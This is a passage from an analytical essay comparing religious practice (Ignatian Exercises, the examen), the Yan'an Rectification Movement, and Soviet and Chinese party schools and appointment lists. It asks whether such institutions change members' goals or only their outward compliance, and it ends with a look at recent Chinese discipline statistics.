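The exercises also seem to have affected how people experienced God more than whether they did. Of the 53 people in the prayer group who answered, 39 said they now experienced God more as a person, compared with 17 of the 48 who heard lectures. Ten people in the prayer group and two in the lecture group clearly described an overwhelming emotion they associated with God. For unusual sensory experiences that seemed meaningful, such as hearing a voice, the figures were six and one, which the grant report describes as "not strong differences". The two groups were equally likely to say they had heard from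 God that month, but the lecture group heard from him more through scripture, and the prayer group more through feelings and images.

Random assignment makes these results better evidence than the testimony of people who chose to pray. But most of the outcomes were self-reports from volunteers who answered a notice about "spiritual transformation". A month later, people in the prayer group were still more likely to say that the practice had changed their faith, but that doesn't show whether what they wanted had changed.

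The trial also tested only one part of what Ignatius designed. Participants had no election to make, and the recordings totaled 12 hours of prayer, compared with 150 hours in a full retreat of five hours a day for thirty days. A full retreat could have much larger effects, or different ones.

Before the trial, 25 of the 34 participants from the Vineyard, a charismatic Protestant church, said they had felt God almost tangibly present, compared with 6 of the 13 Catholics. Luhrmann and Morgain think people's experiences depend partly on what their church teaches them to expect, though the groups were small and participants weren't randomly assigned to churches. If they are right, exercitants from the same order may have similar consolations because they share expectations, which would make their choices more alike even if every director obeyed annotation 15.

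### Studies of the examen and of retreats

Plante, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial Assessing the Psychological Benefits of a Daily Examen-Based Practice*, tested a secular version of the examen on 115 students at a Jesuit university. Over two weeks, 57 of them attended ten 15-minute online sessions, while the other 58 were on a waiting list. The researchers found significant differences between the groups in hope, meaning in life and life satisfaction. The difference in hope came mostly from a decline in the waiting group, whose average score fell from 35.0 to 32.3. The examen group's average barely moved, from 35.1 before the sessions to 35.4 two weeks after they ended. The examen may have protected students during a bad few weeks of term, or the waiting group's decline may have been due to chance.

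The study measured nine outcomes and made no correction for testing so many. The usual strict correction would require a *p*-value below about 0.006 (0.05/9), and neither hope (0.009) nor the presence of meaning (0.030) would pass. More importantly, people report on the hope questionnaire whether they are energetically pursuing their goals, so a student who wants to get rich and one who wants to help the poor could give the same answer.

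Researchers have also studied the brains of people on seven-day Ignatian retreats. According to *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a systematic review, Newberg and colleagues found less binding to dopamine and serotonin transporters, the proteins that clear these chemicals from the gaps between nerve cells. Lower binding in part of the basal ganglia, a region deep in the brain, went along with higher self-transcendence scores. Wintering and colleagues found changes in the connections between some brain regions. Neither result measures what the retreatants wanted afterwards.

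Research on meditation has measured something closer to indifference. *Psychological Effects of a 1-Month Meditation Retreat on Experienced Meditators* reports that scores for "non-attachment" rose by 11.2% among people on the retreat and by 6.6% in a comparison group. However, Ignatius wanted indifference only as a means to serving God, and a person can become less attached to everything without caring more about serving God or anything else.

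Researchers could test the Exercises directly by asking people facing decisions like Diego's to rate each option for comfort and for service to God, then randomly assigning half of them to make the Exercises before choosing. If the method works as Ignatius intended, comfort should predict the choices of that half much less than the choices of the others. Checking only whether people who made the Exercises chose more alike wouldn't be enough, because annotation 15 allows them to choose differently.

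## The Yan'an Rectification Movement, 1942 to 1945

Between 1942 and 1945 the Chinese Communist Party put its members through a long course of reading, self-criticism and interrogation called the Rectification Movement. It began in Yan'an, the town in north-west China where the Party had its wartime headquarters, and spread to the other areas the Party controlled. Some of its methods resembled those of a religious order, such as regular self-examination judged by a superior. A novice could leave the order, but anyone who left Yan'an during the movement risked being taken for a deserter or a spy.

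### Why the Party wanted to change its members

Fetter (2026) reports in *Mao Zedong and the Yan’an Rectification Movement* that, by the Party's own estimate, membership had grown from about 40,000 in 1937 to more than 800,000. Most of the newcomers were peasants who couldn't read, but students and intellectuals had also come from the cities to resist Japan. Wu, in *延安的鐵菩薩* ("The Iron Bodhisattva of Yan'an"), thinks patriotism and liberalism had influenced these students and intellectuals more than Marxism. The Party was also short of supplies. Japanese troops were sweeping through its territory, and the Nationalist government, its nominal ally, had cut off the Party's subsidy and was blockading it.

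Mao Zedong also wanted members to learn their Marxism from him. His main rival, Wang Ming, had spent years in Moscow and owed much of his standing to Soviet support. Mao had already defeated Wang at a leadership meeting in September 1941.

For the top leaders, then, rectification was largely about power. Ordinary members experienced it differently, according to *A Xinling History of the Rectification Campaign* (Huang, 2023), a study of the participants' inner lives (*xinling* means roughly heart and spirit). The Party openly tried to make its members want the same things. It mainly wanted to rid them of "liberalism", by which Mao meant putting personal interests ahead of the revolution. It hoped to produce what Huang calls "transparent people", who hid nothing from the Party and were completely loyal to it.

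### From set texts to life histories

Liu Baiyu, a writer in his mid-twenties, went through rectification at Yan'an and later described it. He and his colleagues began by studying documents from a set of 22 that the Party chose in the spring of 1942. The set included speeches by Mao and an essay by Mao's ally Liu Shaoqi on how to be a good Communist. Offices, schools and army units formed study groups. One army column divided its cadres (people in responsible posts) into those who could study on their own and those who needed help.

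Members then had to write about how the texts applied to their own faults. In April 1942 Mao told them they had a duty to keep a journal and that leaders would inspect it. One guide told reviewers to highlight revealing passages in coloured pen, write remarks between the lines and add a general criticism at the end. Reviewers looked for what the Party called "living thought" and distrusted entries that merely repeated correct political opinions.

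Members also read one another's notes and discussed them in small groups, which in some places met three or four times a week. Each person reported on himself, and the others questioned him until they considered the matter settled. Group leaders prepared speakers beforehand and asked enthusiasts to criticize themselves first, so that others would follow. A fault that came up among close acquaintances could later be discussed in the Party branch and then at a mass meeting.

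Each member had to write a life history covering three generations of his father's family, the household's finances, his friends, his schooling and his reasons for joining the Party. Investigators checked these accounts with relatives and former classmates. Family background mattered because the Party believed class shaped a person's outlook, and many cadres came from families with property.

Small details could cause serious trouble. Yang Guoyu, who had joined the Red Army at 17, wrote that his family owned a three-legged water buffalo. His parents had told him so, and he couldn't explain it. His questioners began to doubt the rest of his story. Eventually an older comrade worked out that Yang's family had paid for three-quarters of a buffalo and another family for the rest.

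Liu Baiyu confessed in his autobiography that he had once struck a maid's hair so that her bun fell loose, and he called this an evil of the exploiting classes. Zhang Ruxin, who was judging the autobiography, rejected it because the sins weren't serious enough. Liu searched himself for worse, failed again, and one night stood on a cliff and considered throwing himself off. His fifth draft passed. By then he had probably learned something about himself, but he had also learned what an acceptable autobiography looked like, and a reviewer had no good way to tell the two apart.

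Even an excellent record didn't protect a cadre from criticism, because it might rest on a bad motive. One cadre in the Jinsui area had served faithfully and rarely made mistakes. With his group's help he discovered that he was arrogant, then that he worked hard because he was afraid of expulsion, and then that he feared expulsion because it would betray the people who had brought him into the Party. Kelman called this kind of motive identification, and the Party disapproved of it because it wanted members to be loyal to the Party itself rather than to their friends in it.

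### The rescue campaign

In 1943 the search for bad thoughts turned into a search for spies. The Party had some reason to worry. Wu describes a Nationalist training class at Hanzhong whose graduates had got into schools, government offices and even the military security service in the Yan'an area. But one graduate, Wu Nanshan, had confessed in 1940 and given information that led security officers to others. By the end of 1942 they had exposed most of the Nationalist agents in the area. Estimates of the number range from 32 to 56.

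Kang Sheng, who ran the Party's security service, drew a much broader conclusion. The agents had been young and had worked in many offices, so he thought screening should reach everywhere and concentrate on young people from outside. When a colleague asked how to interrogate suspects without evidence, Kang reportedly replied that if there were evidence, there would be no need to interrogate them. In late 1942 his staff had already obtained a model confession from Zhang Keqin, a 19-year-old student, after questioning him for days without rest.

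On 15 July 1943 Kang opened the rescue campaign with a speech called "Rescuing Those Who Stumble". Suspects could save themselves by confessing. Interrogators used threats, sleep deprivation and sometimes torture, and suspects who confessed often named others. The novelist Ding Ling confessed to spying for a Nationalist organization. She wrote in her diary that she had turned everyone she knew into threads of an espionage network. She called the two months a nightmare.

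Liu Baiyu remembered a mass meeting where people wept and beat their chests as they confessed. The closer two people were, the more aggressively they shouted at each other, because each wanted to look sincere. Onlookers can't have learned much from these displays about who believed what.

Estimates of the scale vary widely. Official Party historians usually say that more than 10,000 cadres took part in the study stage at Yan'an, and they say the rescue campaign turned up over 1,400 suspected agents there in about two weeks. Frank Dikötter, in *The Tragedy of Liberation* (2013), gives more than 15,000 alleged agents and spies by 1944. If he is right, the Party accused more than 250 people for every real agent, even by the highest estimate of how many there were, and it had caught most of the real agents before the campaign began.

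Bitter Winter, an online magazine about religious freedom and human rights, gives much higher figures of at least 30,000 people purged and about 10,000 executed, which it attributes to unnamed scholars. The figure for executions is hard to accept without better evidence. In August 1943 Mao ordered that the campaign should kill nobody and leave most suspects free. Local officials didn't always obey such orders, but they would have had to disobey on a huge scale to execute 10,000 people.

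Historians also disagree about who was responsible. In the official account, Kang caused the excesses and Mao stopped them. Wu replies that Kang couldn't have launched the campaign without Mao's support. The leaders had a spy close to the general who was planning a Nationalist attack, so Wu also thinks they deliberately exaggerated the danger. Gao, in *红太阳是怎样升起的* (*How the Red Sun Rose*), links the end of the campaign to a telegram of 22 December 1943 from Georgi Dimitrov, the former head of the Communist International.

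The Party then reviewed the cases and cleared most of the accused. Mao apologized to audiences at the Central Party School, although Gao puts the word "apology" in quotation marks. According to Wu, the accusations stayed with many of the accused and brought them trouble in later campaigns.

### What happened to Wang Shiwei

Members already knew by then what could happen to someone who disagreed openly. In March 1942 Wang Shiwei, a Marxist theorist at Yan'an's Central Research Institute, published the essay "Wild Lilies". He complained that some leaders were indifferent to young people's troubles and that senior people had better food and clothes than everyone else. He Fang, then a student at the Russian Language School, recalled that classes read the essay aloud and agreed with it. In a survey of the research staff at Wang's institute, 95% more or less sympathized with him.

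They didn't yet know that the leaders had chosen the essay as a bad example. When the leaders called for criticism, opinion reversed almost at once. Wang's colleagues denounced him at a series of meetings in May and June, first for mistaken opinions and then for Trotskyism. The Party expelled him that October. Security officers arrested him in 1943 and executed him in 1947 while the Communists were retreating from Nationalist troops. Mao later said that the security service had made this decision itself and shouldn't have killed him. The Ministry of Public Security cleared his name in 1991.

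A reversal that quick is poor evidence that people had sincerely changed their minds. But He Fang recalled that some of the criticisms of Wang were true and others were invented, and that people came to believe even the invented ones as the campaign went on. If his memory is accurate, people who at first only pretended to agree may have eventually persuaded themselves.

Honest disagreement became even more dangerous in April 1943, when the Central Committee told branches to encourage free criticism. One of the reasons it gave was that traitors would take advantage of the freedom and reveal themselves. A member who understood this had good reason to keep quiet, whatever he thought of the Party's goals.

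### How members came to agree

Study may have persuaded some people. At one Party school, 88 people (35.2%) first believed that even the big bourgeoisie, the richest capitalists, could be revolutionary. By the end, only 3 did. But after rectification, some of those who had changed their minds noticed that the official conclusion overlapped with their old opinion, and claimed to have been right all along. Party investigators concluded that many cadres had yielded to the majority or to people they trusted.

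Members could have given the same answers out of fear, without being persuaded. In Shandong, a county official named Jiang Lin shot himself after Party members rejected his self-criticism. In his suicide note, he wrote about how hard it was to prove what was in his heart. Anyone who heard about him had a strong reason to give the group what it wanted.

Group pressure worked on people who had no obvious reason to fear arrest. Liu Yanjin, a young woman in an army theatre troupe, wrote that she trembled with shame when others called her self-criticism superficial, and resolved to examine herself more deeply. After a two-day meeting at which everyone cried, she wanted to confess too, and to go further than those who had confessed before her.

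The movement also taught members to describe their faults in the same words. Officials in one district classified 91 trainees by their main problem, listing 42 under "individualist heroism", 35 under "liberalism", 12 under "hedonism" and 2 under "warlord complex". As Huang points out, the officials' choice of categories partly determined the result. A vain man and a bored one could both learn to call their fault "individualist heroism", which would make them sound more alike than they were.

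Many also hoped to belong. Liu Yanjin had been lonely, and decided during the movement to become someone who could share her secrets. Another participant felt that declaring his errors made them the enemy of the masses and made him one of the masses. Such feelings can be sincere and still depend on being in the group. Party officials themselves worried that cadres might relapse once the groups broke up and the atmosphere had passed.

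The Party itself judged that the results fell well short of its hopes. An investigation found that even after rectification, about 80% of cadres had not accepted unconditional obedience to the Party. Unconditional obedience is a much more demanding standard than shared goals, since a person can badly want a revolution and still think some orders are wrong. The investigators were also looking for faults. Still, the figure suggests that the Party had not produced many transparent people.

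### Four accounts of the same movement

Gao describes rectification mainly as Mao's struggle to dominate the Party, in which study and self-criticism prepared the way for screening and terror. Frederick Teiwes, in *Politics and Purges in China* (1979), gives more weight to persuasion. He argues that the Party had learned from its bloody purges of the early 1930s and wanted to "cure the illness to save the patient". Comrades would criticize a member harshly, but he could keep his career if he reformed. Leaders were supposed to argue freely before a decision and obey it afterwards. Teiwes recognizes that coercion backed the persuasion, but thinks these norms helped hold the leadership together until Mao himself broke them.

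David Apter and Tony Saich interviewed about 150 veterans for *Revolutionary Discourse in Mao's Republic* (1994). They thought people at Yan'an became a community by interpreting the same texts together, which they called "exegetical bonding". Mao told stories about China's humiliation and the Party's survival, and members learned to retell their own lives as part of those stories. Huang is closest to this view but pays more attention to what individuals wanted for themselves. He calls the movement "quasi-coercive" and argues that many participants already longed to improve themselves and save their country. Some wrote that giving themselves to the Party brought them joy and peace.

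Much of this is compatible, because Gao and Huang are interested in different people. Gao's account fits Wang Shiwei, and Huang's fits Liu Yanjin. But there is disagreement about whether the mild part of rectification can be separated from the violent part. Huang tends to treat the rescue campaign as an exception, and his translators think he separates the two too neatly. Jiang Lin's case supports the translators, because ordinary criticism ended in a suicide in Shandong, which Gao identifies as the only base area that never launched a rescue campaign.

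Huang deliberately leaves out people who escaped or passively resisted, and Apter and Saich could interview only survivors, decades later. Both methods are therefore likely to overstate how much conviction there was.

### What a diary written for inspection can prove

An admission of fault is normally good evidence because it can harm the writer. During rectification, readers wanted such admissions, so a self-accusation could be as insincere as a boast. Hu warns in *The Thought Remolding Campaign of the Chinese Communist Party-state* that surviving confessions are often untruthful because the Party made their writers act as their own interrogators. Officials in Shandong saw the same problem at the time and advised against insisting on inspection early on, because fear of it led to wordplay and self-deception.

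An inspected diary may reveal little about its writer's loyalty, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 40 out of 100 diarists are truly devoted to the Party. If all 100 expect an inspector, perhaps 95% of the devoted (38 people) and 90% of the rest (54 people) will write devoted entries. The chance that the writer of a devoted entry means it is then 41% (38/92), barely above the 40% of diarists who are devoted. If the diaries were private, perhaps 80% of the devoted (32 people) and 20% of the rest (12 people) would write such entries, and the chance would rise to 73% (32/44).

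Inspected diaries are still good evidence of what members thought the Party wanted and how fluently they could express it. They are better evidence of a writer's own feelings when they contain things that no reviewer would have asked for. Examples include Ding Ling's nightmare and a passage by Fan Yuanzhen, a student in Yan'an, who wrote that the more she dug into her faults, the less she could find in herself that had ever been good. In *Doing Self-Criticism Like a Woman*, Licandro (2018) finds that women writers in socialist China also used self-criticism for their own purposes, such as describing physical pain or inequality between the sexes.

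A diary can also misdate a change of heart. Yu Min, who later worked in film, recalled in his memoir that he pretended to accept his comrades' criticisms while inwardly resisting them, and came to agree only after a long and uneven process. A diary entry from the meeting might have recorded a change that hadn't happened yet.

### How Yan'an veterans turned on one another

Members' later conduct is a better test. In July 1959 the Party's leaders met at Lushan during the Great Leap Forward, a drive to industrialize and collectivize China that was already causing famine. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote privately to Mao. He praised the Leap's achievements but criticized its exaggerated reports and the waste of making steel in backyard furnaces. Mao circulated the letter and treated it as an attack on the Party. Other Yan'an veterans, including Liu Shaoqi, joined in criticizing Peng.

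Peng was still angry that comrades had criticized him for forty days at a meeting in Yan'an in 1945, and he said he was surely entitled to twenty days of his own. But he confessed to serious errors and lost his post. In 1962, when the political climate had eased, he sent the leadership a very long letter denying that he had ever led a plot. He had been in the Party for more than thirty years when he confessed, and he had complied without being persuaded.

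The quarrel at Lushan was mainly about means. Peng would have had little to complain about if the furnaces had made good steel and the harvest reports had been true. But Mao's authority was also at stake, and accurate harvest figures couldn't settle that.

The leaders who condemned Peng may not have disagreed with him. Some had their own doubts about the Leap, but they had learned to put the Party's unity above their own judgment. This would explain how they could reach a unanimous decision while privately disagreeing about the policy. It would also mean that rectification had been better at teaching members to unite behind the Party than at making them think alike.

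Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries, lost his post for sympathizing with Peng. Security officers had earlier held him at Yan'an as a suspected spy. His wife, Fan Yuanzhen, who had anxiously examined her own thinking in 1942, now informed on what he had said in private. She may have acted from conviction, but as the wife of a disgraced official she also had good reason to be afraid.

Mao turned on Liu Shaoqi in the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966. Liu had helped him defeat Wang Ming and was by then head of state. Kang Sheng helped build the case against Liu. The Party expelled Liu as a traitor in 1968, and he died in custody the next year. Newspapers across the country denounced his essay on how to be a good Communist, which members had studied carefully in 1942. Peng Zhen, who had helped run the Central Party School during rectification, had already lost power.

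Mao accused Liu of wanting to restore capitalism, which would make this a conflict over goals. Little in Liu's record supports the charge. After the famine he was willing to let peasants farm more land for themselves, but that could have been a way to feed a socialist country. The two men may still have wanted different kinds of socialism. Liu seems to have wanted an orderly state under a disciplined Party, while Mao wanted people to go on struggling, even against Party officials. Mao also feared that his successors would repudiate him. His wish to have the final say was agent-relative, so he could have clashed with Liu even if they had agreed about everything else.

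The veterans may still have been sincere when they agreed in 1945. After winning the civil war, they had to decide how fast to collectivize farms and how much to tolerate private plots across the whole country. They could put off such questions while the party was besieged in the hills, just as Sister Agnes and Sister Joan had no need to argue until someone proposed evening classes.

Liu Baiyu became a senior cultural official. In 1957 he helped lead the attack on Ding Ling at meetings of the Party's writers, and decades later he still defended rectification as a painful but necessary stage. Huang thinks he was sincere, which is plausible, though Liu had also benefited from the Party. Ding Ling, by contrast, spent years in exile and in prison, yet she went on professing loyalty to the Party after it restored her membership, possibly to protect herself. If both of them meant what they said,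 Liu had helped ruin someone who shared his cause all along.

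## Party schools and control of appointments in the Soviet Union and China

A campaign like the one at Yan'an is too disruptive to run all the time. For everyday control of their officials, the Soviet and Chinese parties relied instead on party schools and the nomenklatura, a list of posts that a party committee fills or approves. Party schools teach officials doctrine and administrative skills, and the nomenklatura makes their careers depend on the party.

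The schools shape officials and the party uses the list to select them, but each method strengthens the other. The party officials who decide promotions also decide who goes to the schools, and they see reports on how each student did. An ambitious official therefore has good reason to master the doctrine whether or not he believes it.

### The Soviet lists and the Higher Party School

*Elites in Soviet and post-Soviet societies* (Matonyte, 2002) dates the Soviet appointment system to the early 1920s. *Why Russia's Democracy Never Began* (Snegovaya, 2023) describes it as covering every significant post in government and state enterprises, and key jobs in culture, education and the media. Each Party committee, from the district up to the Central Committee in Moscow, had its own lists of posts. Appointments to posts on its main list needed its approval. For less important posts, a lower body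 chose and the committee kept a record. The sociologist Olga Kryshtanovskaya estimated that the Central Committee's lists covered about 400,000 posts, of which the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, handled at most 1,800.

The lists included elected posts, so anyone who stood for secretary of a provincial Party committee already had the approval of the Central Committee's Secretariat. *Local Elites and Transition in Russia* (Hughes and John, 2001) explains that the Party also moved leading officials around the country to stop them from putting their own region first.

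The Central Committee founded the Higher Party School in Moscow in 1939. The school and its regional counterparts taught mid-career officials Marxism-Leninism, Party history, economics and management, often for two years. The Central Committee's Academy of Social Sciences trained theorists and ran short courses for senior officials.

Boris Yeltsin was on one of those short courses in 1976 when the Central Committee sent for him. By his own account, a series of leaders, ending with Leonid Brezhnev, the head of the Party, interviewed him and told him that he would run the industrial province of Sverdlovsk. The provincial committee duly elected him that November. Bonet (1995) recounts that when Yeltsin's patron, Riabov, told him that colleagues had criticized him, Yeltsin tried to find out who they were and to block the promotions of those he suspected. The story comes from Riabov, who thought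 Yeltsin vindictive, but it shows how an official could use the appointment system for his own purposes while the Party still regarded him as reliable.

In August 1991 Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, suspended the Communist Party, and in November he banned it. He may have believed in its goals in 1976 and changed his mind later. His interviewers could not have learned from the selection process whether he believed in the party's goals, because everyone who hoped to run a province gave the same answers.

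### How Soviet officials seized what they managed

Soviet officials' conduct in the Party's last years is better evidence of what they wanted, because the Party was losing its power to reward and punish them. Solnick (1996), in *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China*, compares their behavior to a bank run. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms gave local officials more control over the money and property they managed. Some took it for themselves, and Moscow rarely stopped them. Others saw this and concluded that the hierarchy might not last, so anyone who stayed honest could end up with nothing.

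The Komsomol, the Party's youth league, shows how quickly this could happen. In 1987 it began letting 56 large local branches manage their own money, and by 1989 each level of the league had almost entirely separate finances. Its central leaders invested in banks and companies, including Menatep, which became a very large business. Solnick thinks they were trying to protect the centre's assets from the collapse. In March 1991 the league's head told him that if a republic's committee broke away, it could not claim a share of these investments. By then the Lithuanian and Estonian leagues had already closed or left.

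Some made-up numbers show why such a run can start suddenly. Suppose an official's career is worth 100 to him if the hierarchy survives and nothing if it collapses. He could seize a factory worth 60 instead. If *p* is the chance of collapse and *d* is the chance that the Party catches him and takes everything back, he stays loyal as long as

100(1 − *p*) > 60(1 − *d*) − *b*,

where *b* is how much it would trouble him to rob the Party.

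| Official | Chance of punishment (*d*) | Cost to his conscience (*b*) | Seizes the factory once the chance of collapse passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynic, closely watched | 50% | 0 | 70% |
| Cynic, no longer watched | 0% | 0 | 40% |
| Believer, no longer watched | 0% | 30 | 70% |

The watched cynic and the unwatched believer behave identically, so the Party can learn little from decades of good conduct under supervision about which one it has. When supervision ends, the chance of collapse at which the cynic would take the factory falls from 70% to 40%. If he already thought the chance was 50%, he takes the factory at once, which makes collapse look more likely to everyone else.

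*Stealing the State*, Solnick's book on the same subject, describes how officials went from quietly taking liberties to openly disobeying their superiors. This is strong evidence that many of them cared less about the Party's property than about their own prospects. It is weaker evidence about whether they shared the goal of socialism, because a factory director might have taken control of his plant to keep it running when the ministry stopped sending supplies. The leaders of the failed coup of August 1991 had also risen through the appointment lists, and they risked prison to preserve the Soviet state, though they were defending their own power too.

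Ordinary members seem to have had little enthusiasm either. In a 1992 survey reported by McAllister and White, about half of former Party members said they had been mainly or wholly inactive. However, Yeltsin had banned the Party by then, which gave them a reason to play down their involvement.

### What became of the nomenklatura

Many officials did well under the new system. In *From Soviet Nomenklatura to Russian Élite* (1996), Kryshtanovskaya and the political scientist Stephen White traced the careers of people who held power under Yeltsin. About three-quarters of the top leadership and 61% of the business elite had come from the nomenklatura. According to Kryshtanovskaya's later figures, which Snegovaya quotes, the share among regional leaders was 78% in 1992 and 66% in 2002.

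The figures don't prove that these people had never internalized the Party's goals, even though they were soon running private banks or a government that was selling off state industry. The lists had covered nearly every important job in the country, so almost anyone with experience of running a province or a large factory had been on one. A new government that cared only about experience would have hired many of the same people. Some of the committed Communists presumably refused to join the new elite or found no place in it, and studies of that elite don't count them.

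The results also depend on whom researchers count. *New Top Elites for Old in Russian Politics* (1999) looked at much smaller groups, the 135 people at the very top in late 1988 and the 98 who were there in 1996. Hardly anyone moved directly from the first group to the second, although most of the newcomers had held fairly senior jobs. Officials a few steps down seem to have replaced their bosses. Many had reason to want to, because elderly leaders who stayed in office until they died had blocked their careers.

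Lane (1997), in *Transition under Eltsin*, objects to studying the elite by counting how many of its members once held Soviet posts. He argues that the nomenklatura was never a united group, and that researchers need to study the elite's values and outlook instead. He is right as far as goals are concerned. Hughes and John tried to do this in 1997 by interviewing 97 influential people in the Siberian city of Novosibirsk. They tested whether those who had held elite posts before August 1991 were less favourable to change and privatization than newcomers, though even such interviews can't show what someone believed in 1985.

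Snegovaya thinks that the system taught officials loyalty, subordination and a patronizing attitude to the public, and that they kept these habits when they gave up communism. That would explain why they welcomed Vladimir Putin's return to a strict hierarchy. By her count, about 60% of the hundred most powerful people under Putin between 2010 and 2020 had started out in the nomenklatura or had parents in it.

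If Snegovaya is right, Soviet officials had internalized a way of governing much more deeply than the goals it was meant to serve. But people at the top of a hierarchy usually benefit from restoring it, whatever their training. She also argues that the threat of losing their privileges gave officials strong incentives to internalize the ideology, but that threat may have produced only compliance.

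### How an official rises in China

China copied the Soviet lists and still uses them. Since 1984 each level of the Chinese Communist Party has mostly controlled posts one level below its own. Suppose Zhao Min, the Party secretary of a township, is a candidate for deputy head of her county. The Party committee of the city above the county makes the decision. Under the Party's 2019 rules on selecting officials, it would go roughly like this:

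1. **Nomination.** The committee's organization department, which handles personnel, proposes filling the vacancy and describes the kind of person it wants. Officials in the county recommend candidates at a meeting and in private interviews. Their recommendations count, but the department doesn't have to choose the most popular person.
2. **File review.** Staff check Zhao's age, education and career in her personnel file and compare what she has declared about her family's property and businesses with official records. They ask the discipline office for its opinion and look into any specific complaint against her.
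3. **Training.** The department has probably already sent her to a Party school course for promising younger officials, and it considers how she did there. If she hasn't had the required training, she must complete it within a year of her promotion.
4. **Assessment.** An inspection team asks her superiors, colleagues and subordinates about her political reliability, honesty, ability and results.
5. **Promotion.** The city's Party committee discusses her and votes. The department announces its choice for at least five working days so that people can object. The county's people's congress then formally gives her the job.

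These steps can catch a forged degree or an undeclared flat. They are worse at revealing what Zhao wants, because everyone who questions her can help or harm her career. Her subordinates may know how she behaves when no superior is present, but if she is likely to get the job, they have a reason to praise her.

A March 2026 bulletin from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics includes two recent rules that add more supervision. One has Party committees hold supervisory talks with the heads of the organizations below them. The other is a notice on discipline while the Party replaces its local leaders, when candidates have the most to gain from bribes or favours.

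### What Party schools teach and whom they promote

The Central Party School in Beijing trains senior officials and some younger ones the Party expects to rise. Mao, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping each headed it. Provinces, cities and counties run nearly 3,000 lower-level schools. The Party's 2023 training regulations require leading officials from county level upwards to spend at least three months, or 550 class hours, in training every five years. At least 70% of the time on the schools' main courses must go to Party theory and "Party spirit", which includes loyalty and self-discipline. The rest can cover subjects such as economics, law or handling emergencies.

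The anthropologist Frank Pieke did fieldwork in Chinese Party schools, mainly in the south-western province of Yunnan, for *The Good Communist* (2009). He saw that officials on a course left their offices and lived together as students for weeks or months. They heard lectures on doctrine, ate together and made friends in other departments who might be useful later. Pieke argued that the experience helped officials see themselves as a special governing elite. This self-image may make them more cohesive, but in Kelman's terms it is closer to identification than to internalization.

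Cheek writes in *Xi Jinping's Counter-Reformation* that by the 2000s the Party's doctrinal campaigns were "dead on arrival for most cadres". He thinks Xi has been trying to reverse this since 2012 by reviving the methods of Yan'an. He compares serious rectification to Bible study in small groups run by the local police. The comparison suggests that it is hard to know whether the revival has worked, because few people in such a group would admit to losing their faith.

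In *Training the Party* (2015), the political scientist Charlotte Lee compared officials who had attended Party schools with otherwise similar officials who had not, and found that the attendees were more likely to be promoted. This could be because the schools make people better officials, or because the Party sends its best prospects there.

An example shows how misleading the raw comparison could be. Suppose an organization department thinks that 200 of its 1,000 officials are promising. It will promote 60% of the promising officials and 15% of the rest, whether or not they attend party school. It sends 160 of the promising officials and 40 of the rest to party school.

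| Group | Promising | Others | Promoted | Promotion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | 160 | 40 | 96 + 6 = 102 | 51% |
| Did not attend | 40 | 760 | 24 + 114 = 138 | 17% |

Officials who attended are three times as likely to be promoted, although the school has had no effect on anyone's chances. Lee's method, which matches officials by age, education and rank, removes some of this bias, but not the part that comes from things the department knows and the data don't include, such as a powerful patron's good opinion.

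A fairer test would choose at random among equally promising candidates when a course has too few places. Even then, a higher promotion rate among graduates wouldn't show that the lessons had changed their goals, because they might have risen through people they met or because the certificate itself counted. Evidence about goals would have to come from how those admitted and those turned away behaved when unobserved.

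### What the discipline figures count

China's published figures on officials who break the rules might seem to show how many have not adopted the Party's goals as their own. The Party's discipline commission and its state counterpart punished 983,000 people in 2025, up from 889,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *China punishes 69 senior officials, as anti-corruption drive deepens* (2026). The newest figures cover January to September 2026. The case numbers in the table come from Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官方公布1-9月纪检监察机关立案省部级及以上干部73人* (2026). The numbers of people punished come from Liberty Times' *中國前3季90省部級高幹遭立案調查 比2024全年還多* (2025) and UDN's *陸官場大清洗 前三季68萬人受處分、省部級及以上官員105人* (2026).

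| Rank | Cases opened, Jan–Sept 2025 | Cases opened, Jan–Sept 2026 | Punished, Jan–Sept 2025 | Punished, Jan–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial or ministerial and above | 90 | 73 | 41 | 105 |
| Department or bureau | 3,704 | 4,203 | 2,953 | 3,680 |
| County | 31,000 | 34,000 | 24,000 | 28,000 |
| Township | 106,000 | 114,000 | 84,000 | 92,000 |
| Ordinary officials | Not given | Not given | 90,000 | 89,000 |
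| Rural, company and other staff | Not given | Not given | 476,000 | 467,000 |
| Total | 789,000 | 800,000 | 677,000 | 680,000 |

The total number of people punished hardly changed, although UDN called this a great purge of officialdom in its headline. More than two-thirds of those punished in 2026 were village, company and other staff rather than officials in the ranks above them. But punishments at the provincial or ministerial level rose from 41 to 105, while new cases at that level fell from 90 to 73.

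The two figures for senior officials move in opposite directions partly because cases take time. In 2025 the authorities opened 115 cases against senior officials but punished only 69, so they probably started 2026 with dozens of unfinished cases. Caixin's *China Campaign Against Graft Is Targeting More Senior Officials* (2026) cited the first-quarter figures, including 56 punishments at this level, as a sign that the campaign was intensifying. Much of the increase in punishments may instead have come from finishing investigations opened in 2025.

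Over a longer period, enforcement has clearly grown. In the first nine months of 2023 the authorities punished 405,000 people, according to Shine's *54 senior officials probed by discipline watchdog in first 3 quarters*. The figure for the same months of 2026 is 68% higher. But the number punished depends on both how many people break the rules and how likely the authorities are to catch them, so the rise doesn't show whether the Party is becoming more honest or more corrupt. For example, if misconduct fell by 20% while the chance of being caught rose from 5% to 10.5%, punishments would still rise by 68%.

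Public accusations against officials fell from 996,000 in the first nine months of 2025 to 847,000 in the same months of 2026, yet the authorities opened slightly more cases. This suggests that the number of cases depends more on investigators' own efforts than on the volume of complaints. Accusations may have fallen because officials behaved better or because people became less willing to accuse them.

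The figures also mix very different offences. Party discipline forbids publicly opposing the leadership's policies as well as taking bribes, so an official can break it out of conviction. Many cases are minor. In the first nine months of 2025, half of the 1.38 million instances inspectors handled ended in criticism, a talk or a written inquiry, and fewer than 5% involved suspected crimes.

Politics also affects the timing of investigations. The Central Committee opened a meeting on strict control of the Party on 26 October 2026, and a national congress is due to choose new leaders in 2027. Investigating an official just before the congress may stop a corrupt person from being promoted, or it may remove someone's rival.

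### Whether dependable incentives are enough

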